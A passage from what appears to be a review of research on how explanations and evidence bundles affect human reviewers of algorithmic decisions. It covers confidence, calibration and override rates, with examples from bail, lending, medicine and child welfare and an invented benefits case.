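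*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool that applies the idea to skin images. The user uploads an image, selects one of seven diagnoses and sees evidence for and against it. The paper demonstrates the software, and Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, noted that no one had yet tested it empirically.

The tool uses a measure called weight of evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, define it for a fact and an option as

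weight = log [P(fact, if the option is true) ÷ P(fact, if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it. If the facts are independent of each other, their weights add up.

Ana's case illustrates the calculation, with invented numbers. Nine in ten suspensions like hers are right, so the odds of undeclared income start at 9 to 1. An earlier payment to the same person for exactly the same total appears in one in 1,000 cases of undeclared income and one in ten cases without it. Its weight for "undeclared income" is therefore log(0.001 ÷ 0.1), or about −4.6. This lowers the odds to 0.09 to 1, so the probability of undeclared income drops from 90% to about 8%.

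However, a model can calculate weights only for the facts it uses. The benefits office's system does not use outgoing payments, so the January transfer would have no weight under either option, and the caseworker would never see it.

Le and colleagues tested the approach on house prices, with 302 online participants who had no special expertise. Each participant judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, based on six features. The model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw its recommendation and the weights for it. A second group saw those weights but not the recommendation. A third saw the weights for all three price levels, without a recommendation.

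| | Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its weights | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Same weights, recommendation hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Weights for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Compared with the recommendation, evidence on all three prices cut agreement with wrong answers by about 21 points and agreement with right answers by about seven. That trade-off is good when half the recommendations are wrong, but it gets worse as the model becomes more accurate. Even if every reviewer who stopped agreeing with a wrong answer chose the right one, which is generous with three options, the evidence would lower accuracy once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. At 90%, the loss would be about four points. An office that cares much more about missed errors might still accept that loss.

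Le and colleagues also report better decisions, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities people state and what turns out to be true. Lower scores are better. The score was 0.27 with evidence on all three prices and 0.29 with the recommendation, which is a small improvement. The score depends on how sure people were as well as how often they were right.

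Kornowicz found no improvement. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The evaluative AI group could press buttons to see which characteristics were evidence for and against an above-median income. Their average Brier score was 0.23, the worst of the five groups, compared with 0.20 for people working alone and 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation. None of the differences was statistically significant. Groups with evidence took 10 to 16 seconds longer per case than people working alone, who averaged 41 seconds.

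Several things could explain the difference between the two experiments. Le and colleagues' participants saw evidence by default, while Kornowicz's had to ask for it, and only 63% opened both sides every time. The earlier experiment had three options and the later one had two. Kornowicz's participants made only four estimates each, which makes individual scores noisy.

Both experiments tested a layout that sets out both sides, and the results are mixed. Participants could already see facts such as the age of the house or whether the person had a degree. The system only added how much each fact counted, much like the list of inputs on the caseworker's second screen. Neither experiment tested whether the layout works better with documents the reviewer can verify, such as Ana's bank statements.

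### What goes into a bundle

None of the experiments described here tested a complete bundle (the original records, the rule, and the material against the recommendation) in a real high-risk decision. Participants solved mazes, answered trivia questions, and guessed prices and incomes. The closest study used real contracts, but the legal staff played an invented role and nobody's rights depended on their answers. An organisation that builds a bundle today has to base its design on tests of single parts.

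A system that gets the decision wrong may also pick the wrong evidence. In one of Le and colleagues' house-price questions, all the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the right answer was high. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues had a more hopeful result in a follow-up to their contract study, in which they told 43 people that the model had probably made a mistake. Those who found the highlights useful mostly said that the highlights had led them to the relevant clause. The model had found the right passage but given the wrong answer.

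An evidence bundle can correct the second kind of error but not the first. If the benefits office's system also selects the documents, it will probably select only incoming payments. One way to avoid this is to set the bundle's contents in advance for each type of case, for example every transaction with the same person over the past year. The caseworker then gets the January transfer whether or not the system would have selected it.

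**Contrary material.** Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where a person must decide which is closest. A line to the recommended exit doesn't help her much, because she still has to find the other two routes. Lines to all three would let her compare them. Fok and Weld offer this as a conjecture, but the same reasoning applies to evidence bundles. If a bundle supports only "wages", the caseworker has to construct the case for "repaid loan" herself.

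A reviewer can catch an error only if the bundle contains the decisive document, she opens it and she understands what it means. Suppose the bundle contains the document for 80 out of 100 wrong suspensions, caseworkers open it in three-quarters of those cases, and they understand it in nine out of ten of the cases where they open it. They then catch 54 errors. If they opened it only as often as Kim and colleagues' participants opened a link, they would catch about 19. At that lower rate, including the document in all 100 bundles would add only about five more.

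The second group in the house-price experiment saw evidence without labels showing which price it supported. They disagreed with the model in 41% of the cases where it was right, compared with 24% for people who saw labelled evidence on all three prices. Many in the second group said they ignored the evidence and went by the features of the house. The two groups also saw different amounts of evidence, so labels may explain only part of the gap. Labels take little effort to add, though, and a hurried caseworker who reads "This transfer suggests a repaid loan" knows what to check.

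Reviewers can see a summary before or after its source. The closest evidence compares people who see a recommendation before making their own judgement with people who see it afterwards. According to Le and colleagues' overview of earlier research, people who see the recommendation first are faster and more confident but accept more wrong advice. In studies with radiologists, however, those who judged first also made less use of advice that was more accurate than they were. A summary that reads "three undeclared payments, consistent with wages" is close to a recommendation, so putting it after the bank statements might make reviewers less likely to accept it when it is wrong, but also less likely to use it when it is more accurate than they are.

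*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a prototype for skin cancer diagnosis that shows AI-extracted findings in grey until the user confirms them, then turns them blue. Case summaries could also use this colour coding, so that caseworkers would at least see which statements came only from the system. But a hurried caseworker could confirm them all without reading them.

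Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues estimate that 272 words take about a minute to read. If an approval is supposed to take five minutes, the caseworker can read at most 1,360 words, with no time left to think. Adding documents to the bundle makes it more likely to include the decisive one, but makes her less likely to reach it. Marking the relevant lines and leaving the rest available gives her a quick first check, but she again depends on whoever marked them.

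### When reviewers of a bundle agree

Organisations often begin with a small pilot. Suppose the benefits office gives its new bundle to three caseworkers, who accept 91% of the recommendations and say they are very confident. Like an override rate, the acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many errors they caught, and their high confidence adds little evidence. When Theta was wrong, links raised people's average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, yet fewer than a third of their final answers were right.

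If the 91% meant that the three caseworkers agreed with one another, it would not help much, because they all read the same bundle. If the January statement is missing from it, all three will probably suspend Ana's benefit and have good reason to feel sure, since nothing in the bundle suggests they are wrong. Three more caseworkers with the same bundle would probably do the same. To find the mistake, the office needs someone who works from Ana's full bank records.

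## Reviewers' reported confidence compared with their accuracy

The three caseworkers who tried the new bundle said they were very confident. The office can use that answer only if it knows what they were confident about. Studies of explanations collect at least four kinds of self-report, and articles often group them as "trust" or "acceptance".

| Self-report | A question for Ana's caseworker |
|---|---|
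| Confidence | How sure are you that your decision about Ana's benefit is right? |
| Trust | How far do you trust the system that recommended the suspension? |
| Perceived usefulness | Did the list of inputs help you decide? |
| Perceived understanding | Do you understand why the system recommended a suspension? |

Only the first question, on confidence, is about the decision, so only its answers can be compared with a reference answer case by case. Confidence, understanding and trust also don't always rise together. A caseworker who has seen the January transfer may be certain of her override and understand exactly why the system went wrong, but trust the system less than before.

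Trust ratings help to predict whether people will use a system. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians. Five found that explanations raised trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. But more trust is an improvement only if people follow the system more when it is right, and trust ratings don't measure that. In one of the ten studies, explanations made 41 medical practitioners more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. Another study used radiologists' confidence in their readings of knee scans as a stand-in for trust, although confidence in a reading is different from trust in the system. It found no association between confidence and accuracy,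 but it had only 13 radiologists.

Evidence is mixed on whether ratings of usefulness reflect how AI support affects reviewers' decisions. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, the ratings bore no relation to how closely intensive-care doctors followed the AI. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. They worked alone, then with an AI's estimate, and then with an added explanation that compared parts of the image with similar parts of earlier scans. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved their estimates at the last step (a correlation of −0.74 between the helpfulness rating and the change in error).

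That is a strong relationship, but it comes from ten people, and Nicolson and colleagues tested many other possible predictors. One clinician wrote that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its conclusion, and that clinician's average error grew by 4.6 days, the largest increase of the ten. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians before the last step, such as their age or experience, predicted who would benefit. An office could therefore learn something by asking caseworkers whether an explanation helped, but only after they had used it.

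Perceived understanding is the easiest of the four to produce without any real benefit. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, distinguishes between whether an explanation seems coherent to people, whether it reflects how the model decided, and whether it helps people achieve their goals. An explanation can seem coherent without doing either of the other two, and readers then feel they understand a process that the model did not use.

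Cohen and colleagues found that people's ratings matched their performance much better on law school admission questions than on visual puzzles. On the puzzles, people who read a language model's rationales rated their understanding at 4.10 out of 5 but corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors. People who saw the AI's probabilities for each answer gave a similar rating, 4.21, and corrected 37.5%, although the differences in correction between the groups just missed statistical significance. On the admission questions, the group with rationales gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, and was also the most accurate, at 72.5% compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. However, this group rated its trust in the AI at 4.45 out of 5, even though the AI got four of the ten questions wrong.

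### Four experiments that showed the explanation last

Explanations raised confidence but not accuracy in the visual-puzzle experiment, which tested 27 master's students. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students picked an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heatmap or a rationale. At each of the three steps they could change their answer, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

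The AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% at the first step to 49.8%, but it did not raise their average confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81, a statistically significant increase, while accuracy fell to 48.8%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Cohen and colleagues also looked separately at the 206 cases in which a student's first answer had differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, the share of students' answers that were right was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, the share fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. So there is no sign that the explanations helped students recognise errors, a gain that the average could have hidden. With only 27 students, a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

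*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, decided whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. They diagnosed the same 15 images first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with an explanation added. The explanation named features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or an off-centre area without structure, and outlined where the AI had found them.

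Clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 66.2% in the first phase (without AI), 72.3% in the second (with the AI's diagnosis) and 73.2% in the third (with the explanation). The increase from the second phase to the third was not statistically significant: 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

The paper reports much larger effects on confidence and trust, but its percentages overstate how far the ratings moved. Explanations reportedly increased confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52% compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, both statistically significant. The group averages in the paper rose by only about 3.5% each, with confidence going from about 7.5 to 7.8 on the ten-point scale and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0. The reported percentages are probably higher because Chanda and colleagues averaged the percentage changes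 of individual ratings. If one rating goes from 4 to 8 and another from 8 to 4, the average rating stays at 6, but the average percentage change is +25%.

The trust ratings were also a poor measure of the system, because they depended a lot on whether the AI agreed with the clinician and hardly at all on how sure it was. Clinicians' average trust rating was 7.55 when they agreed with the AI's diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. In the last phase, the screen indicated whether the AI had found strong or only weak evidence, yet average trust was practically the same in both cases (6.95 and 6.96).

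Clinicians' overall agreement with the AI rose from 77.1% to 79.5% when the explanation appeared, a small but significant increase. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, so clinicians overrode 32.1% of the errors instead of 37.0%. That difference was not significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a slight improvement in catching errors to a drop of about 11 percentage points. Higher confidence did not go with better error detection, though this does not prove that the explanation caused harm.

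In the gestational-age study, the AI's estimate cut the average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further gain was not significant. Confidence rose slightly at both steps, while trust, if anything, fell after the explanations, so using either measure as a substitute for the other would have given the wrong result. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1, though neither change was significant. One clinician found the explanations "very confusing" because the highlighted regions often seemed unrelated to the scan.

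He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to set insulin doses for 40 patient records. Three specialists agreed on the reference doses. The clinicians worked without AI, with the AI's suggested dose, and with that dose plus a list of the factors behind it.

The table puts the four experiments side by side. For the two dosing and age-estimation tasks, lower numbers mean better decisions.

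| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Visual puzzles: confidence (of 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |
| Melanoma: balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma: confidence (of 10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Gestational age: average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Gestational age: confidence (of 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
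| Insulin: average error (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Insulin: confidence (of 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

In all four studies, confidence rose when the explanation was added, but the explanation did not significantly improve average performance over the AI's answer alone. The insulin study is the least clear example of confidence rising without better performance. Its average error fell by about as much when the explanation appeared as when the AI's dose did, and although neither reduction was significant on its own, the combined reduction was. With eight clinicians, He and colleagues could easily have missed a real benefit from the explanation.

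The four junior clinicians dosed significantly more accurately with the full system, while the four seniors' accuracy barely changed. Both groups became more confident, so confidence ratings alone would have made the system look equally helpful to both.

In ten cases, He and colleagues also shuffled the factors and effects listed in the explanations so that they no longer made medical sense, and didn't tell the clinicians. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for juniors. This suggests that the clinicians did read the explanations. But the "benefit" score combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so it can't show whether the faulty explanations led to worse doses or only made the clinicians less sure.

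### Answering the same case a third time

These four experiments share a weakness because every participant saw the explanation last, after answering the same case twice. By then they had spent more time on the case, had practised the task, and may have remembered their earlier answers. Any of these could have raised their confidence even if the third screen had been identical to the second.

The students in the puzzle experiment went through all three steps on each puzzle before starting the next. The clinicians had breaks between phases: at least 24 hours in the gestational-age study, a week in the insulin study and two weeks in the melanoma study. A break makes it harder to remember a particular image, but it doesn't remove the effect of practice. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that clinicians who did not find the explanations helpful may have been more confident in the last stage simply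 because it was their third time through the task.

Repetition may not explain the whole rise in confidence, since confidence in the puzzle experiment did not increase between the first and second steps. But each half of that experiment continued until the student had disagreed with the AI four times or finished eight puzzles, so students often found at the second step that the AI had chosen a different answer. This could have lowered their confidence and cancelled out any gain from a second look. Part of the later rise could then be students recovering from that doubt.

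The melanoma study tests this better, but only for trust. In the first phase, clinicians marked their own reasons for each diagnosis. When they later agreed with the AI, they trusted it slightly more if its reasons overlapped with theirs. Overlap was not significantly related to trust in the second phase, when they hadn't yet seen the AI's reasons. Repetition alone would not produce that pattern, so the content of the explanations seems to have mattered. But the correlation was small (0.087) and came entirely from images that both the clinician and the AI called melanoma. For moles, more overlap went with slightly less trust.

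The order also affects the accuracy figures. If practice improved the clinicians' third attempt in the melanoma study, the explanation contributed even less to the extra 0.9 points, but its effect may have been larger if they were tired or bored by then.

### Experiments in which explanations did not raise confidence

Researchers can avoid the order problem by showing each screen to a different group of people. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues did this with 300 online participants in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020). Half predicted whether people had a high income, and half predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Within each half, one group had no AI, one saw the AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction and a short rule explaining it. After each of their 50 predictions, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then learned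 whether they were right.

In Alufaisan and colleagues' study, people who saw the AI's prediction were slightly more confident than people without AI. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to confidence, accuracy, or how often people followed the AI. The researchers had predicted that explanations would raise confidence.

It does not refute the staged experiments, though. Each of the two AI groups had about 100 people. If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of around 0.6 points, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a point or more. The explanation step added 0.20 points in the puzzle experiment and 0.06 in the gestational-age study, so an effect that small could have gone undetected. The two sets of results are compatible with either explanations or repetition raising confidence a little.

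Rosenbacke and colleagues describe another experiment, by Gaube and colleagues, in which 223 doctors read chest X-rays with or without marks showing the relevant area. The marks had no meaningful effect on how confident doctors were in their diagnoses, but they made the internal and emergency medicine doctors more accurate, though not the radiologists. This is the reverse of the puzzle result. An office that tested the marks by asking doctors how sure they felt would have rejected them, even though they helped the less specialised doctors.

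### How to tell whether confidence is justified

The studies so far don't show whether the extra confidence was a mistake. A student who rates her confidence at 3.81 out of 5 hasn't said how often she expects to be right, and she might have been too unsure to begin with. To check, the researcher has to ask for her confidence as a percentage and compare it with her accuracy.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of decisions that are right. A caseworker is well calibrated if she is right in about 70% of the decisions in which she is 70% confident, about 90% of those in which she is 90% confident, and so on. Being more confident when right than when wrong is a separate ability, often called discrimination. One measure of it is the probability that she was more confident in a randomly chosen right decision than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half.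 A score of 0.5 means her confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

Suppose a caseworker makes 100 decisions, of which 70 are right, and says she is 70% confident in every one. Her average confidence equals her accuracy. To work out her Brier score, count a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and average the squared gaps from her stated confidence:

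0.70 × (1 − 0.70)² + 0.30 × (0 − 0.70)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

The office now adds a fluent rationale. She makes exactly the same 100 decisions, but says she is 85% confident in each:

0.70 × (1 − 0.85)² + 0.30 × (0 − 0.85)² = 0.01575 + 0.21675 = 0.2325

The reviewer was perfectly calibrated but is now overconfident by 15 points, and her Brier score is worse. A survey would show a clear improvement in confidence, even though the decisions have not changed and no claimant is better or worse off.

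The same rise in confidence would have improved her Brier score, from 0.2325 to 0.21, if she had started at 55% and moved to 70%. To tell whether a rise is an improvement, the office needs to know how often she is right as well as the size of the rise.

Her discrimination score is 0.5 in all of these versions because she reports the same confidence for every case. The last two rows of the table show a caseworker who is just as accurate but varies her confidence.

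| Confidence in 100 decisions, 70 of them right | Average | Overconfidence | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all | 70% | 0 points | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 85% on all | 85% | 15 points | 0.2325 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 (45 right), 50% on 50 (25 right) | 70% | 0 points | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 100% on the first 50, 60% on the other 50 | 80% | 10 points | 0.18 | 0.74 |

The caseworker in the last row is overconfident, but her ratings are more useful than the perfectly calibrated ones in the first row because the office can use them to choose which cases to recheck. A colleague who rechecks the 50 cases she was less sure about will see 25 of her 30 mistakes, compared with an expected 15 if he picks 50 cases at random.

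Alufaisan and colleagues provide some evidence, the best here, that people's confidence carries information about their accuracy. They calculated each participant's accuracy at each confidence level that participant used. Participants tended to be more accurate when they were more confident, with a correlation of 0.48. Because this compares people with themselves, it doesn't just reflect differences between bold and cautious participants.

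Alufaisan and colleagues describe the participants as "fairly well-calibrated", but a correlation can't show that. Confidence and accuracy would be strongly correlated for someone who was right 50% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 65% at the highest, even though 35% of the decisions they made with "full confidence" would be wrong. The correlation of 0.48 is also between confidence and average accuracy at each level. Confidence probably predicts single decisions less well, because chance affects a single decision much more than an average.

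Participants also found out after each of their 50 predictions whether they had been right, so they could learn when to be confident. Ana's caseworker rarely gets such feedback. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy among the 13 radiologists, but that sample was too small to show how common this is.

Whether confidence tracks accuracy also matters when people decide whether to take advice. In the puzzle experiment, students adopted the AI's conflicting answer in 81.8% of cases when their initial confidence was lowest and in 35.9% when it was highest. Relying on confidence in this way is sensible for people who tend to be right when they feel sure, but it leads people whose confidence is unrelated to their accuracy to keep wrong answers and give up right ones for no good reason.

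The benefits office could therefore use differences in a caseworker's confidence to choose cases for a second look, once it has checked that her less confident decisions are wrong more often. It can't use her average confidence to decide which screen works better. In the example, the second look would still miss the five mistakes she was 90% sure about.

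## Override rates taken from records rather than experiments

In most of the experiments so far, participants made a few dozen decisions at most, and nobody lost a loan or a benefit because of them. An office that already uses a recommendation system has a log of thousands of real approvals and overrides, which reflects the conditions its caseworkers work under. They know that a suspension may leave a claimant unable to pay her rent, they may be on their twentieth file of the day, and after a year with the same screen they have habits that a one-hour experiment can't produce.

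It is much harder to learn from a log what an explanation did, because offices rarely hand out explanations at random. Suppose the benefits office attaches evidence bundles mainly to complex cases. In this invented log, bundles reduce overrides by a fifth in both kinds of case:

| | Routine cases overridden | Complex cases overridden | All cases overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a bundle | 40 of 800 (5%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |
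| With a bundle | 8 of 200 (4%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 168 of 1,000 (16.8%) |

Anyone who read only the last column would conclude that bundles almost double the override rate. The office can correct for this if it recorded which cases were complex, but caseworkers often notice difficulties that nobody records. The same problem arises when explanations are optional, because a caseworker is more likely to open one when she already has doubts.

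### When nobody sees the outcome of the other decision

Judging which overrides in a log were correct also requires reference answers, and for many types of decision these exist only for cases decided one way. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision selects which cases get an outcome.

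Take 1,000 invented loan applications, with a loan officer reviewing each recommendation:

| System recommended | Officer decided | Applications | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend | Lend | 760 | 684 | 76 |
| Lend | Refuse | 40 | unknown | unknown |
| Refuse | Lend | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 150 | unknown | unknown |

The officers overrode 9% of the recommendations. Of the 50 overrides that led to a loan, 40 were correct and 10 were wrong. The other 40 overrides led to refusals, so the bank has no outcomes for them. If all 40 applicants would have defaulted, the officers raised accuracy by seven percentage points compared with the system alone. If all 40 would have repaid, the officers lowered it by one point. The 150 applications that both the system and the officer rejected don't affect this comparison, but they may include many from people who would have repaid,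 and the bank will never count those rejections as errors the officers missed.

We can fill the gaps by assuming that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same credit profile, but only if the officers had no reason for refusing beyond that profile. An officer might refuse someone because she knows that his employer is about to close, which the credit profile doesn't show. Such information is the main reason for involving an officer in the decision.

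Selective labels are a problem for predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will return to court, when one possible decision prevents the event from happening or being seen. Ana's case doesn't have this problem, because an auditor can check her bank records whatever the caseworker decided.

### Judges and risk scores

The most careful field evidence comes from courts, mostly from bail hearings in the United States. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases the defendant without a deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the defendant's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.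 The judges received the scores and the recommendation in randomly selected cases, but the researchers calculated the recommendation for every case.

The rates below follow from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues publish for 1,891 cases.

| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Cash bail recommended | 56.7% | 48.4% |
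| Signature bond recommended | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Judges who never saw the tool's recommendation made the same decision 69.9% of the time, and showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5%. An ordinary court log would contain only the right-hand column, so a reader might wrongly conclude from the 75.5% that the tool guides three-quarters of bail decisions. The log would also obscure how much more often judges rejected recommendations for cash bail (nearly half) than those for release (about a ninth).

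Random assignment also gets around part of the selective labels problem. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases without the recommendation, judges release 750 people, of whom 150 commit a new crime and 600 don't. Out of 1,000 cases with it, they release 720, of whom 130 commit a crime and 590 don't. Let G be the number in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows G, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average. A mistake is either a release followed by a crime or cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble:

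Mistakes without the recommendation = 150 + (G − 600) = G − 450

Mistakes with the recommendation = 130 + (G − 590) = G − 460

So in this example the recommendation prevents ten mistakes per 1,000 cases, even though the total number of mistakes is unknown. In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the recommendation did not change their rate of mistakes. The formula alone tended to do worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have committed a crime.

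In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this trial and other research on risk assessment in courts. They describe overrides as frequent in three field studies but give a rate only for the Wisconsin trial, saying that judges who received recommendations followed them 70% of the time. The published counts give 75.5% for those judges. The 70% figure matches how often judges who did not see the recommendations made decisions that agreed with them.

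Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is weaker because judges who override often can still accept many wrong recommendations.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges choose the right cases to override, using bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. A judge might override the algorithm because she prefers to release more people, which is a separate matter from how well she predicts. The study therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, it estimates how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again, and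 compares that with how many of the people she released did so.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, so their outcomes are missing. The court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others, so the researchers used outcomes under lenient judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. Their result depends heavily on this estimate. In a cruder calculation that allowed for anything from none to all of the detained defendants misbehaving, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

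With the better method, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. The other 10% beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found that the two groups overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so a court could not have identified its best judges from their override rates.

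The better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Every judge received a report with the risk scores, the recommendation, all the factors behind the scores, and further details such as the charges and the defendant's address. In about 10% of cases, a pretrial officer had also noted an aggravating factor. The weaker judges gave too little weight to these aggravating factors, which predicted misconduct well, and too much to an out-of-state address, which didn't. Since all the judges received the extra information, the study can't show how they would have decided without it.

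Felony sentencing adds another difficulty because judges have legitimate aims besides preventing crime. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to risk assessments but departed systematically from the recommendations, which suggests they also had other goals. Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. A judge who gives a young offender a shorter sentence than the score implies may accept the predicted risk but think that youth calls for leniency. Scoring her override against later crimes would count this difference in aims as a prediction error.

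None of these court studies varied the explanation. They provide evidence on whether judges follow scores and whether judges improve on them, but not on whether better reasons from the tool would change how often judges override it.

### A human check on algorithmic loan pricing

The lending evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, a poster at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference) uses loan applications from 2007 to 2020 at LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lending platform. An algorithm set each loan's interest rate. The platform then selected some borrowers for verification by a person, including a random subset who needed no further review. Woo and colleagues compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical credit profiles.

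Verified borrowers ended up with significantly higher interest rates. The size of the human adjustment also helped to predict who would default, even after taking the algorithm's rate into account. This could be because reviewers judged risk well, or because the higher rates themselves caused defaults by making loans harder to repay. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016 that changed interest rates for reasons unrelated to individual borrowers. They conclude that the adjustments mostly reflected risks the algorithm had missed.

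Woo and colleagues believe that reviewers processed the same information differently from the algorithm. They also think reviewers made some increases out of caution, because they were unsure of the algorithm or feared blame for a bad loan. Verification may also have turned up facts that weren't in the credit profile, in which case the benefit came more from new evidence than from human judgement.

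The study measures interest rates, so it doesn't provide an override rate, and it didn't compare different explanations. It also covers loans with observable repayment, so it can't show how well people decide whom to refuse.

An experiment in car lending by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams seems to contradict this. Morse (2024), in a slide in *AI Innovation for Credit* that quotes their paper, reports that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two results can both be true, because even if an algorithm outperforms a person who assesses an application from scratch, a person who checks the algorithm's result can still improve the decision.

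### Child-welfare staff and wrongly computed scores

The closest thing to a natural test of error detection comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool scored most reports from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm. It labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", although staff could still decline to investigate one if a supervisor approved. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, so staff had seen wrong scores in some cases.

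De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and compared them with staff decisions. They used records from January 2015 to December 2017 and left out cases where the law required an investigation. Staff investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, an override rate of 34%. Where the fault had produced the label, they investigated 57%, an override rate of 43%.

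Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have carried the mandatory label whether the displayed score was high or low.

These figures alone don't show whether staff used the score. A hotline worker who never looked at it would also appear to correct it, since the facts of a serious case point towards an investigation whatever the score is. But staff did not ignore the tool altogether. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the reports that met the mandatory threshold, up from 58%, while the share of all reports investigated stayed at around 45%. Most likely, staff gave the score some weight and gave the rest of the file more.

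The recalculated score is also a poor reference answer, because the score the tool would have displayed if it had worked properly can still be wrong about a child. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore checked what happened after the investigations. Of the investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others. This supports the view that staff had recognised real risks. However, the check covers only the reports that staff investigated, so selective labels remain a problem for the children whose reports they set aside.

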